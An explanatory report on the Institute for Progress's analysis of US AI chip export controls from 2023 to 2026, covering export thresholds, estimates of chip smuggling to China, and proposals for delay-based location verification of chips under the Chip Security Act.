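# The Institute for Progress on AI Chip Export Controls and Smuggling, 2023 to 2025

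## What did the US chip rules restrict, and what gaps did IFP see in them?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of chips used to build and run advanced AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. It has revised them several times, usually after chip designers or buyers found a way around the previous version. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank on innovation policy, argued in 2025 that the revisions came too late and left too many gaps.

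IFP was founded in 2022, according to *Institute for Progress* (2025), a profile by Giving Green, which funds its energy work. Its staff also cover science funding, immigration, biotechnology and infrastructure. On its *Team* page, IFP lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its funders. It also says there that it takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments, which would exclude Nvidia and its rivals. Open Philanthropy has long been a large funder of work on AI risk.

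Four people did the IFP chip work covered here. Tim Fist, who directs emerging technology policy, had been a machine-learning engineer and head of strategy at an AI hardware company. He then worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, where he is still an adjunct fellow. Saif Khan had been an adviser to the Secretary of Commerce and a director at the National Security Council. Tao Burga had worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on policy for compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. Georgia Adamson joined from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and now also advises a centre within the Commerce Department.

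IFP published very little on chip controls before 2025. Its list of Fist's work has nothing for 2023, and for 2024 it has pieces on building American data centres and one on a foundation to support NIST, the federal standards agency. IFP published its first paper with proposals on chip exports in March 2025. CNAS, not IFP, published the December 2024 working paper on securing the chip supply chain that Fist and Burga wrote with Vivek Chilukuri.

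### What the thresholds measure

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and building or using it takes an enormous number of multiplications. AI chips do many of these at once. During training, they process huge amounts of text or images and adjust the model's numbers to improve its predictions. During inference, they run the finished model, for example to answer a question one fragment of text at a time.

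Training and inference make different demands on a chip. Training mostly needs fast calculation and fast links between thousands of chips. During inference, the chip repeatedly fetches the numbers that make up the model from memory as it produces text, so memory speed often limits how fast it can run. This memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers place right beside the processor.

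BIS based its thresholds mainly on computing speed. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. TPP does not include memory speed. Nvidia's H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. The H100, which American labs were buying in bulk in 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800.

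### From the A800 to the H20

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia kept the calculating speed but slowed the links to make the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that it could lawfully sell in China. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, and on October 23 the government told Nvidia to stop exporting the H800 immediately. The Institute for Progress noted in *The H20 Problem* (2025) that the chip had by then been on the market for nearly seven months.

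Under the October 2023 rule, BIS restricted chips based on TPP and performance density, which is roughly TPP per unit of chip area. Nvidia could no longer get a chip past the rule by slowing its links to other chips, but it could still do so by slowing the chip's calculations. Its next chip for China, the H20, has about 15% of the H100's TPP. But its memory delivers 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35, because BIS had set no limit on memory bandwidth. The H20 is therefore poorly suited to training a large model from scratch but good at running one. IFP said it was 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference, citing a figure that the analysts SemiAnalysis published in November 2023, when the chip had only just become public.

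This mattered more as inference became more important. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 use a lot of computing power for each answer. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones, and in reinforcement learning a model generates many attempts so that the better ones can guide its training. IFP argued that these uses had made inference part of frontier development, and that industry engineers could see the H20's importance almost a year earlier. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, since IFP itself did not propose controlling the chip until March 2025.

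IFP made that proposal in *An Action Plan for American Leadership in AI* (2025), its response to a White House consultation. It suggested restricting any data-centre chip whose attached memory delivers more than two terabytes per second. The best Chinese chip offered 1.6, so the limit would have blocked the H20 but no chip whose memory bandwidth China could already match. In April IFP added a simpler option, restricting any data-centre chip packaged with memory that BIS already controlled as a separate part. It also argued that an existing rule on supercomputers probably made the largest H20 orders illegal.

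In December 2024, BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold as a separate part. This hurt Huawei, which designs its own AI processors but cannot get enough HBM for them inside China. BIS did not control memory already attached to a finished chip, so a Chinese company that could not buy HBM separately could still buy an H20 that included it. This gap helped companies that wanted to run AI models, but not Huawei, because moving memory from one chip to another is impractical.

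A month later, in January 2025, BIS issued a due diligence rule for foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. A foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the designer has US approval or the foundry can show otherwise. It can no longer rely only on the customer's statement of what a chip is for.

### The AI diffusion rule

The largest change also came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. It extended some form of chip restriction to all countries except 18 close allies and partners, which formed the top tier. China and the other countries under US arms embargoes formed the bottom tier and remained closed to chip exports. Nearly all other countries fell into a middle tier, where buyers had two main ways to get chips without applying for a licence each time.

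An exception for small orders let a company import 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and with no country-wide limit. A separate authorisation for large buyers required them to accept on-site inspections and be able to verify that their chips had not left the country. BIS named one way to do this, which was estimating a chip's location from the time a signal takes to reach it and return.

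IFP objected to the exception for small orders, which its March submission called a likely "weak link". It calculated that sixty shell companies ordering 1,700 chips each could bring in about 100,000 H100s, as many as the largest data centres then under construction would hold. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga (2025) added that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up. He signed this proposal as an IFP fellow but published it outside IFP's site. He wanted BIS to cut the allowance to 200 chips in countries it suspected of diversion, but keep the higher figure for chips with security features.

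The sum shows what the exception legally allowed, but it is less useful as a forecast. Burga valued 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, so sixty such orders would cost about $2.5 billion, and sellers would have to fill them for sixty companies with no history. A smuggler could still have used the exception with fewer orders.

Burga approved of the location checks for large buyers, which he considered the clearest recent case of BIS rewarding better security with easier access. He also accepted part of the industry's complaint, agreeing that very broad restrictions weaken American firms and encourage foreign customers to design products without American parts.

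In May 2025, under the Trump administration and amid protests from industry and from US partners, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). IFP seems to have published nothing on the withdrawal, since no title on its lists for Fist, Khan, Burga or Adamson deals with it. The decision made the problem IFP had described worse. It left ordinary firms in Malaysia or Singapore with no US cap, whereas under the rule each could have bought no more than 1,700 chips a year without further checks.

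### Late rules, leaks and DeepSeek

IFP's underlying criticism, set out in *The H20 Problem*, was that the US government had the legal powers it needed but used them late, and that Chinese firms learned of its plans early enough to buy chips before the restrictions took effect. IFP gave three examples.

Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that US officials were considering new limits on China's access to AI chip technology, but BIS did not issue controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until December. IFP wrote that Huawei stockpiled about a year's supply of HBM in the meantime.

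The case of TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, was a failure of enforcement, because a rule was in force and Huawei evaded it. Huawei used shell companies to obtain from TSMC more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. (IFP's higher figure of over three million covers all Chinese firms' AI chips, and only some of that production broke US rules.) IFP estimated that Huawei's stockpiles would make around one million of its Ascend 910C processors, each of which combines two dies. BIS afterwards introduced a duty on foundries to remedy the enforcement failure, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

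The Chinese lab DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models startled Washington in the winter of 2024–25, reported training V3 in under two months on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia could freely sell to China until October 2023. IFP blamed a badly drawn threshold for this. The small-order exception would have allowed as many H800s as H100s, because the two chips have the same TPP. Two shell companies could therefore have used it to import enough chips for V3 in a single year.

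Many people drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek, that the controls were futile. A House subcommittee heard both views on 8 April 2025. Thierer (2025), of the free-market R Street Institute, opened his testimony with a section headed "China Has Caught Up". He told members that the United States would not "bottle up all Chinese AI advances" with export controls (R Street Institute, *Congress investigates threats from China's DeepSeek to U.S. national security*).

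Fist (2025), in *What Lessons Should the US Learn From DeepSeek?*, told the same members that V3 matched American models from about eight months earlier and that DeepSeek had built it on American chips. He quoted the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not money. Fist thought the controls were the main obstacle, and perhaps the only one, to China reaching parity in AI.

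The dispute is partly about DeepSeek's efficiency. Fist accepted that V3 had probably cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable American models, but pointed out that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold every year anyway. Over eight months, that trend would reduce the cost by a factor of about 2.5, which explains only part of the tenfold saving. The rest supports Thierer's position, since it suggests that good engineering can replace a fair number of chips. But it does not show that the controls had no effect. DeepSeek's engineers would presumably have done more with more hardware, as IFP maintained, though nobody can test this. V3 is also weak evidence about a ban on the H800, because no such ban existed when Nvidia was selling the chips. The episode counts most against the way BIS wrote the 2022 rule, which allowed those sales.

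### Renting instead of buying

All of these rules covered the shipment of chips. A Chinese company could also rent time over the internet on chips in a Malaysian data centre. IFP's March 2025 proposals did not address this. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill that year to extend the controls to remote access, and the House passed it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access in November 2026. ABC News reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that attention had by then settled on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and that investigators suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to prevent companies from getting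 round the existing restrictions through computing arrangements in third countries.

The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres already above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers. The first four were on Burga's 2025 list of suspected diversion points.

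Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rental deals contestable, and expects argument over both those claims and the threshold. For the threshold, BIS adds up the computing power within one data centre, or across several that operate as a linked whole, so a Chinese developer that rents 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators would appear to stay below the limit at each one.

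## How many chips were smuggled to China, and how good is the estimate?

Smugglers move controlled chips into China without a licence, usually through a third country, whereas the chips that Chinese companies rent stay in data centres abroad. Smugglers have good reason to hide how many they move, and there are few public estimates. One, by Tim Fist of IFP and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. CNAS published it but takes no institutional positions, so the figure is Fist and Grunewald's, not IFP's or CNAS's. Open Philanthropy, which also funds IFP, supported the work.

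### The 2023 forecast

Fist and Grunewald first estimated the scale of smuggling in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a CNAS working paper from October 2023. By then, reporters in Shenzhen had found traders selling banned chips in small quantities. Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would enter China in 2023, and they expected many more if Chinese buyers made a concerted effort. When they simulated such an effort, the results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, with a 50% chance of more than 12,500 in 2024.

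Large-scale smuggling of AI chips to China seems to have begun in late 2023 or early 2024. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Gregory Allen said he knew of no public evidence of it before October 2023, but industry sources had told him that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024.

The 2023 paper also proposed that BIS estimate smuggling by keeping a register of exported chips and asking owners to produce a random sample for inspection. Suppose 10,000 of a million exported chips are missing. Inspectors would then have a 99% chance of finding any given chip, and the chance of finding all 229 chips in a random sample would be 0.99^229, or about 10%. So if they did find all 229, BIS could be 90% confident that fewer than 10,000 were missing. Fist and Grunewald estimated that this would cost about $11 million a year. By 2025 they thought smugglers could fool manual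 inspections too easily, and preferred to verify location using the chips themselves.

### The evidence for 2024

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, June 2025) sets out four lines of evidence for smuggling. Two of them are that Chinese traders have a long record of evading US export rules and that Chinese developers prefer American chips. Of 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025 whose training hardware is known, just two used Chinese chips. That shows strong demand for American chips, but it does not show smuggling, since developers could have trained the other 20 on chips they had bought legally, such as the H800.

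Press investigations are more direct evidence. Grunewald and Fist counted six news outlets that had reported large-scale smuggling. The Information used interviews and procurement documents to reconstruct one case, in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a local company to act as the buyer. The chips spent some weeks in a Malaysian data centre and then went on to China.

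Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces for H100s and H200s. They found 132 listings, 57 for servers, which typically hold eight chips, and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on one of the sites stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be 57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400, or about 98,000 chips. The two put the implied stock at around 100,000, but they called the data "patchy and likely unreliable" and treated the listings mainly as evidence that a market existed. Some listings were probably fake, and the largest deals probably never appeared online.

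### How the model produces 140,000

The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, a standard way to calculate with quantities that nobody knows exactly. The modeller chooses a plausible range for each quantity. A computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Half of the resulting totals lie above the median and half below.

Grunewald and Fist modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies abroad buy chips in fairly small lots and pass them to resellers in China. In the second, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order chips in bulk, apparently for their own data centres, and send a share of them to China. They gave a 75% chance that only the first route was in use on a large scale in 2024 and a 20% chance that both were, so the result depends mostly on the first route. The remaining 5% covered the possibility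 that the whole framework was wrong.

For that route they needed only two inputs. They put the number of vendors between 38 and 150, because the Wall Street Journal had found about 70 and their own search gave a similar count. They assumed the average vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

As an illustration that is not the paper's own, annual sales can be estimated from the geometric midpoint of each range (the square root of the two ends multiplied together), which is a reasonable middle value for ranges this wide. That gives about 75 vendors selling about 130 chips a month each, or roughly 118,000 chips a year in total. But Grunewald and Fist also worked out from news reports that vendors sold an average of about 200 chips a year each. At that rate, the same 75 vendors would sell only about 15,000 a year.

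The assumption about sales per vendor matters far more than the number of vendors, because the range for sales spans a factor of almost sixty and the range for vendors a factor of four. Grunewald and Fist took the average from news reports, 17 chips a month or 204 a year, as the bottom of their range for sales. They included higher values because journalists had described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because more professional smugglers might have escaped notice. But they accepted that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders, which would make the typical vendor smaller than the reported ones.

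The ranges for the cloud route are similarly wide, with one to ten companies each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The same midpoint method gives about 63,000 chips a year if smugglers used that route. Grunewald and Fist warned that they had probably understated the difficulty of smuggling, because they modelled how it could succeed but not how it could fail.

They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled, with a median of about 140,000. The range was soon omitted, even in their own paper. In one passage they wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, although their model gave a good chance of fewer. In another, arguing for a larger BIS budget, they described 2,100 chips as less than two percent of the estimated total. That is true of the median, but 2,100 chips would be 21% of the total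 if only 10,000 were smuggled.

The range is just as important for judging how much smuggling helped China. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired in 2024 (with a range of 1% to 40%) and 6% of the inference compute (1% to 30%). Most of the rest came from H20s, which Nvidia could still sell legally, and from Huawei's processors.

### Later cases and a newer estimate

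The research group Epoch AI made a new estimate in April 2026. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 169,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of 66,000 to 440,000. It lists the CNAS model's median for that year as 136,000, with a range of 17,000 to 772,000. Epoch AI estimated that smuggling through the end of 2025 totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. That would be about a third of China's total compute.

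The two estimates for 2024 are close but not independent, because Epoch AI reused the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales in half of its model. For the other half, it added up the chips covered by indictments and press investigations, then scaled up the total to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that a quarter of diverted chips are detected, a rate it chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

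The alleged cases came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them made up about nine tenths of that. The larger involves Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people associated with the company, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. Super Micro was not a defendant and said it had cooperated, Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters reported. One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

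The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to an intermediary in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors explicitly traced only $510 million of them to China, in April and May 2025, though they alleged that most of the servers ended up there. Epoch AI estimated that the whole scheme involved about 80,000 chips. If half of those reached China, this one operation moved more than three times Fist and Grunewald's median forecast of 12,500 chips for all smuggling in 2024.

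The other large case, Megaspeed, is much less certain. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them when it audited Megaspeed in late 2025. Megaspeed denies smuggling. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found in them. Epoch AI published its estimate before Nvidia said this, and its total for alleged cases would fall by about 40% without Megaspeed.

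These cases make the bottom of the CNAS range hard to believe. The three individual deals reported in the press came to 9,200 chips, so a total of 10,000 for 2024 would mean that journalists had found nearly all the smuggling. But the cases do not confirm 140,000 either. Much of the Super Micro and Megaspeed evidence concerns 2025, and Epoch AI's other named cases add up to fewer than 30,000 chips over two years. Both large cases also look more like the second route, in which one company orders in bulk, than like the small-reseller trade that accounts for most of the CNAS estimate. Grunewald and Fist may have been roughly right about the scale of smuggling but misjudged who was moving the chips.

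Trade statistics provide a check that is independent of smugglers and prosecutors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $31,000 per chip, the value in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent roughly 100,000 chips. Differences in how the two countries classify and value goods could explain some of the gap.

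Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched open records for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in all.

### Why BIS caught so little

BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024 and one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had made $140 million in profit from three reported cases. They calculated that smugglers could outspend BIS by more than fifteen to one, but that ratio depends on their own estimate of how many chips were smuggled.

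Sellers had little reason to help. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it has reportedly been reluctant to do so. A company that asks few questions about its customers' customers therefore runs less legal risk than one that finds something suspicious and sells anyway.

Grunewald and Fist made five recommendations besides location verification. They wanted Nvidia and its distributors to check buyers more thoroughly, demand the same of resellers and report these efforts to BIS. Anyone transferring more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months would have to notify BIS of the chips' new owner, location and serial numbers. Intelligence agencies would map smuggling networks and pass leads to BIS. Whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty, and private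 citizens could sue violators on the government's behalf. Congress would raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to the $313 million the White House had requested.

Nvidia has since acted on part of the first recommendation. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that the company had created a board committee on export controls and the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Instead of a notification rule, BIS chose the stricter but narrower November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The whistleblower rewards need an act of Congress, and senators from both parties introduced a bill for them in April 2025.

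### Nvidia's changing answer

Grunewald recalled that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling. Huang repeated this in May 2025. The company also argued that illicit trade was a burden on its business rather than a benefit.

Huang gave up that position in December 2026. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he conceded, in more than eleven hours of closed-door questioning by House members, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee in public that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. He said in his written statement that he believed Nvidia had never sold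 restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

That defence concerns what Nvidia believed, which matters legally but is little help in working out where the chips went. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, listed warning signs that Nvidia might have noticed. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023 with no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

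McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the hearings' most important purpose was to learn how many chips had reached China or Chinese shell companies. Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many had gone to Megaspeed, and he did not give a number.

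## Could chips show where they are, and should the law require it?

BIS has few ways to find out where a chip goes after its first buyer takes delivery. IFP wanted to use the chip itself for this. It favoured delay-based location verification, in which a chip replies to a query over the internet and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. The diffusion rule had already named this as a way for large buyers to show that their chips had not left the country.

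### How timing limits distance

A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is different each time, nobody can record a reply in advance.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the query, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably a good deal closer, because signing the reply and passing through network equipment take time too, and cables rarely run straight. (Radio signals travel about half as fast again as light in fibre, so a strict limit would be 1,500 km.)

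Someone hiding a chip can delay its reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look nearer, they would have to make the reply travel faster than light or have another machine answer with the chip's secret key.

The method works best when the server is much closer to the chip than China is. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip in Hainan would need at least 20 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore over fibre. A chip that responds in three milliseconds must be within 300 km, probably in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. The method is harder to use in Hanoi, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. A server there could rule out China only if the reply came within 1.4 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays can take up much of that time.

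Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the possible distance, so the method can often identify a country but not a building. Burga put its precision at tens to hundreds of miles in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method also doesn't show who is using a chip, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass every check even if a Chinese company were renting it.

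Burga accepted that taking a chip offline is fairly easy. A silent chip might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet. Silence gives BIS a reason to investigate, but how useful it is depends on how many legitimately used chips are also silent. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and 1% of them are silent at any time for ordinary reasons. If a smuggler removed 200, the number of silent chips would rise from 1,000 to about 1,200, which inspectors might not notice, but the removal of 10,000 would be obvious.

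### From the CNAS papers to conditional export controls

IFP did not invent the technique, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described in a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, published by CNAS in January 2024, Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers argued that chips could carry mechanisms for enforcing rules on their use, and that commercial chips already had much of what this required. Fist, Burga and Chilukuri also discussed chip security in their December 2024 CNAS working paper. Both CNAS papers give their authors' views.

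The Institute for Progress (IFP) itself adopted the idea in March 2025, in its submission on the AI Action Plan. It proposed that companies in countries where smuggling was suspected should be allowed to import more chips without a licence if the chips had features such as geolocation. It admitted that the hardware was not yet secure enough, describing leading chips as "very vulnerable to invasive physical attacks". It wanted the defence research agency DARPA to run a prize for tamper-resistant casings that would not slow the chips down.

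Burga worked out the scheme in more detail under the name "conditional export controls." BIS would create a "High Security" certificate, and a chip company would apply once for each model rather than for each shipment. The company would have to prove that its security features worked, for example by paying outside experts to attack them. Certificates based on location checks would be available 60 days after the rule's publication, and those based on limiting a chip's performance after ten months. Defeating the protection would have to take time or money for every chip, so that a smuggler could not break one and unlock thousands.

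A customer in a suspect country could import up to 200 ordinary chips a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 certified ones, which would give sellers an incentive to get their chips certified. At Burga's price of about $25,000 per chip, certification would let a seller make up to $37.5 million more in licence-free sales to each such customer every year. A company whose chips already had most of the necessary functions would have good reason to add the rest. If no company applied for certification, BIS would just have a tighter limit.

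Burga cited as a precedent a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. All the major American cloud providers now offer services that meet that standard. But encryption protects data even when an adversary has a copy, whereas a location check has to keep working on hardware the adversary can open. Burga ruled out sales of certified chips to China or Russia for this reason.

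The proposal depended on the diffusion rule. Once the administration stopped enforcing that rule, there was no cap to raise, so certification would have earned chip companies no extra sales. BIS could now reward secure chips by relaxing its November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. The bill covers the advanced chips in BIS's main AI chip categories and computers containing them. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on all these products before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would apply to shipments to Britain and Japan as well as Malaysia.

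The bill calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, without specifying pings. It allows software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), hardware or physical mechanisms. Licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce could keep a register of exported chips with the location and current user of each.

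Commerce and the Defense Department would have a year to study additional mechanisms, including ways to verify what kind of work a chip is doing. They would have to estimate how much each mechanism would cost, how much it would cost to defeat, and whether it would slow the chip or create new vulnerabilities. Commerce would then have two years to require any it judged appropriate. For three years it would also report on new mechanisms and recommend whether chips that had them should face lighter export rules, which is similar to Burga's idea.

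IFP seems to have endorsed location verification but not Cotton's bill. Its submission came almost two months before the bill's text, and Burga's proposal does not mention the bill. Burga warned that requiring features before they were commercially ready could backfire, but he thought it reasonable to require well-understood mechanisms that existing chips could support, such as delay-based location verification. His position supports the core of the bill but not its open-ended later mandates.

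The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and White House offices explore, with industry, using new and existing location verification features to ensure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. But it did not call for a mandate.

### Back doors and customer trust

Nvidia answered publicly in an August 2025 blog post: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor gives an outsider hidden access to a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. The company argued that hackers would eventually find and use any such control, and that customers would stop trusting American hardware.

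A location check needs neither. The server records that a chip has replied and how long the reply took, but it gains no control over the chip. Cotton's original text still gave Nvidia some grounds for concern, because it did not mention kill switches and so did not ban them. It listed methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips among the matters for study, and Commerce could have required such a method without another vote in Congress.

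In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, later claimed that new wording explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the law as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce could not use the act to demand a kill switch, but the clause would not stop a company from building one.

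IFP's position was not entirely consistent. In its March submission, it rejected insecure back doors and kill switches but suggested in the same passage that future chips might depend on renewable operating licences. Burga's draft rule gives revoking a licence as an example of a way to slow down a chip in a forbidden country. Buyers would know about this control in advance, unlike a hidden back door, but many would still call it a kill switch.

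China raised the same suspicion about chips that had no legally required tracker. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the chip. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The episode supports the company's point that talk of tracking can hurt its sales, although Beijing also had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards Huawei. It is weaker evidence about buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf, who have no comparable domestic supplier and might accept a location check in return for easier access to chips.

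The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raised a more technical objection, warning that compulsory location checks could make the chips less secure and endanger the systems that run on them. The risk depends largely on how a company builds the check. Signing a random number with an existing key adds little for an attacker to exploit, but a new program with deep access to the server could add a lot. Cotton's bill would have required Commerce to impose the first requirement within 180 days, and it ordered a study of new vulnerabilities only for the later mechanisms.

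### Privacy, evasion and feasibility

Burga called delay-based verification fully privacy-preserving because a ping carries no customer data and reveals only a broad area. That is fair for the ping itself, but the register in Cotton's bill would contain much more, including each chip's current user. A foreign cloud company might reasonably object to giving a US agency that information.

Burga argued that faking a location would be very difficult at scale. A smuggler might have to extract the secret key from every chip and forge precisely timed replies for thousands of them. He thought only a state-backed group with physical access to the chips could manage this, and even then he expected the effort to slow smuggling and expose failed attempts. No public test has shown how much it would cost to defeat a deployed system, and IFP's remark about physical attacks suggests that the keys in current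 chips are not especially safe. Most smugglers would find it easier to disconnect the chips, so BIS would still need staff to follow up on chips that stopped responding.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Burga had argued that companies could run delay-based checks using functions already on leading chips, without redesigning the hardware. Reuters had reported in May 2025, citing two sources, that Google already tracked its own AI chips across its data centres.

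Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed with the bill's supporters that chip tracking was feasible. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

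### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia was already running a location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it had introduced in 2025 as optional software for data-centre operators. The tool uses servers' operating data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first appearance before Congress, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition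 to tighter controls.

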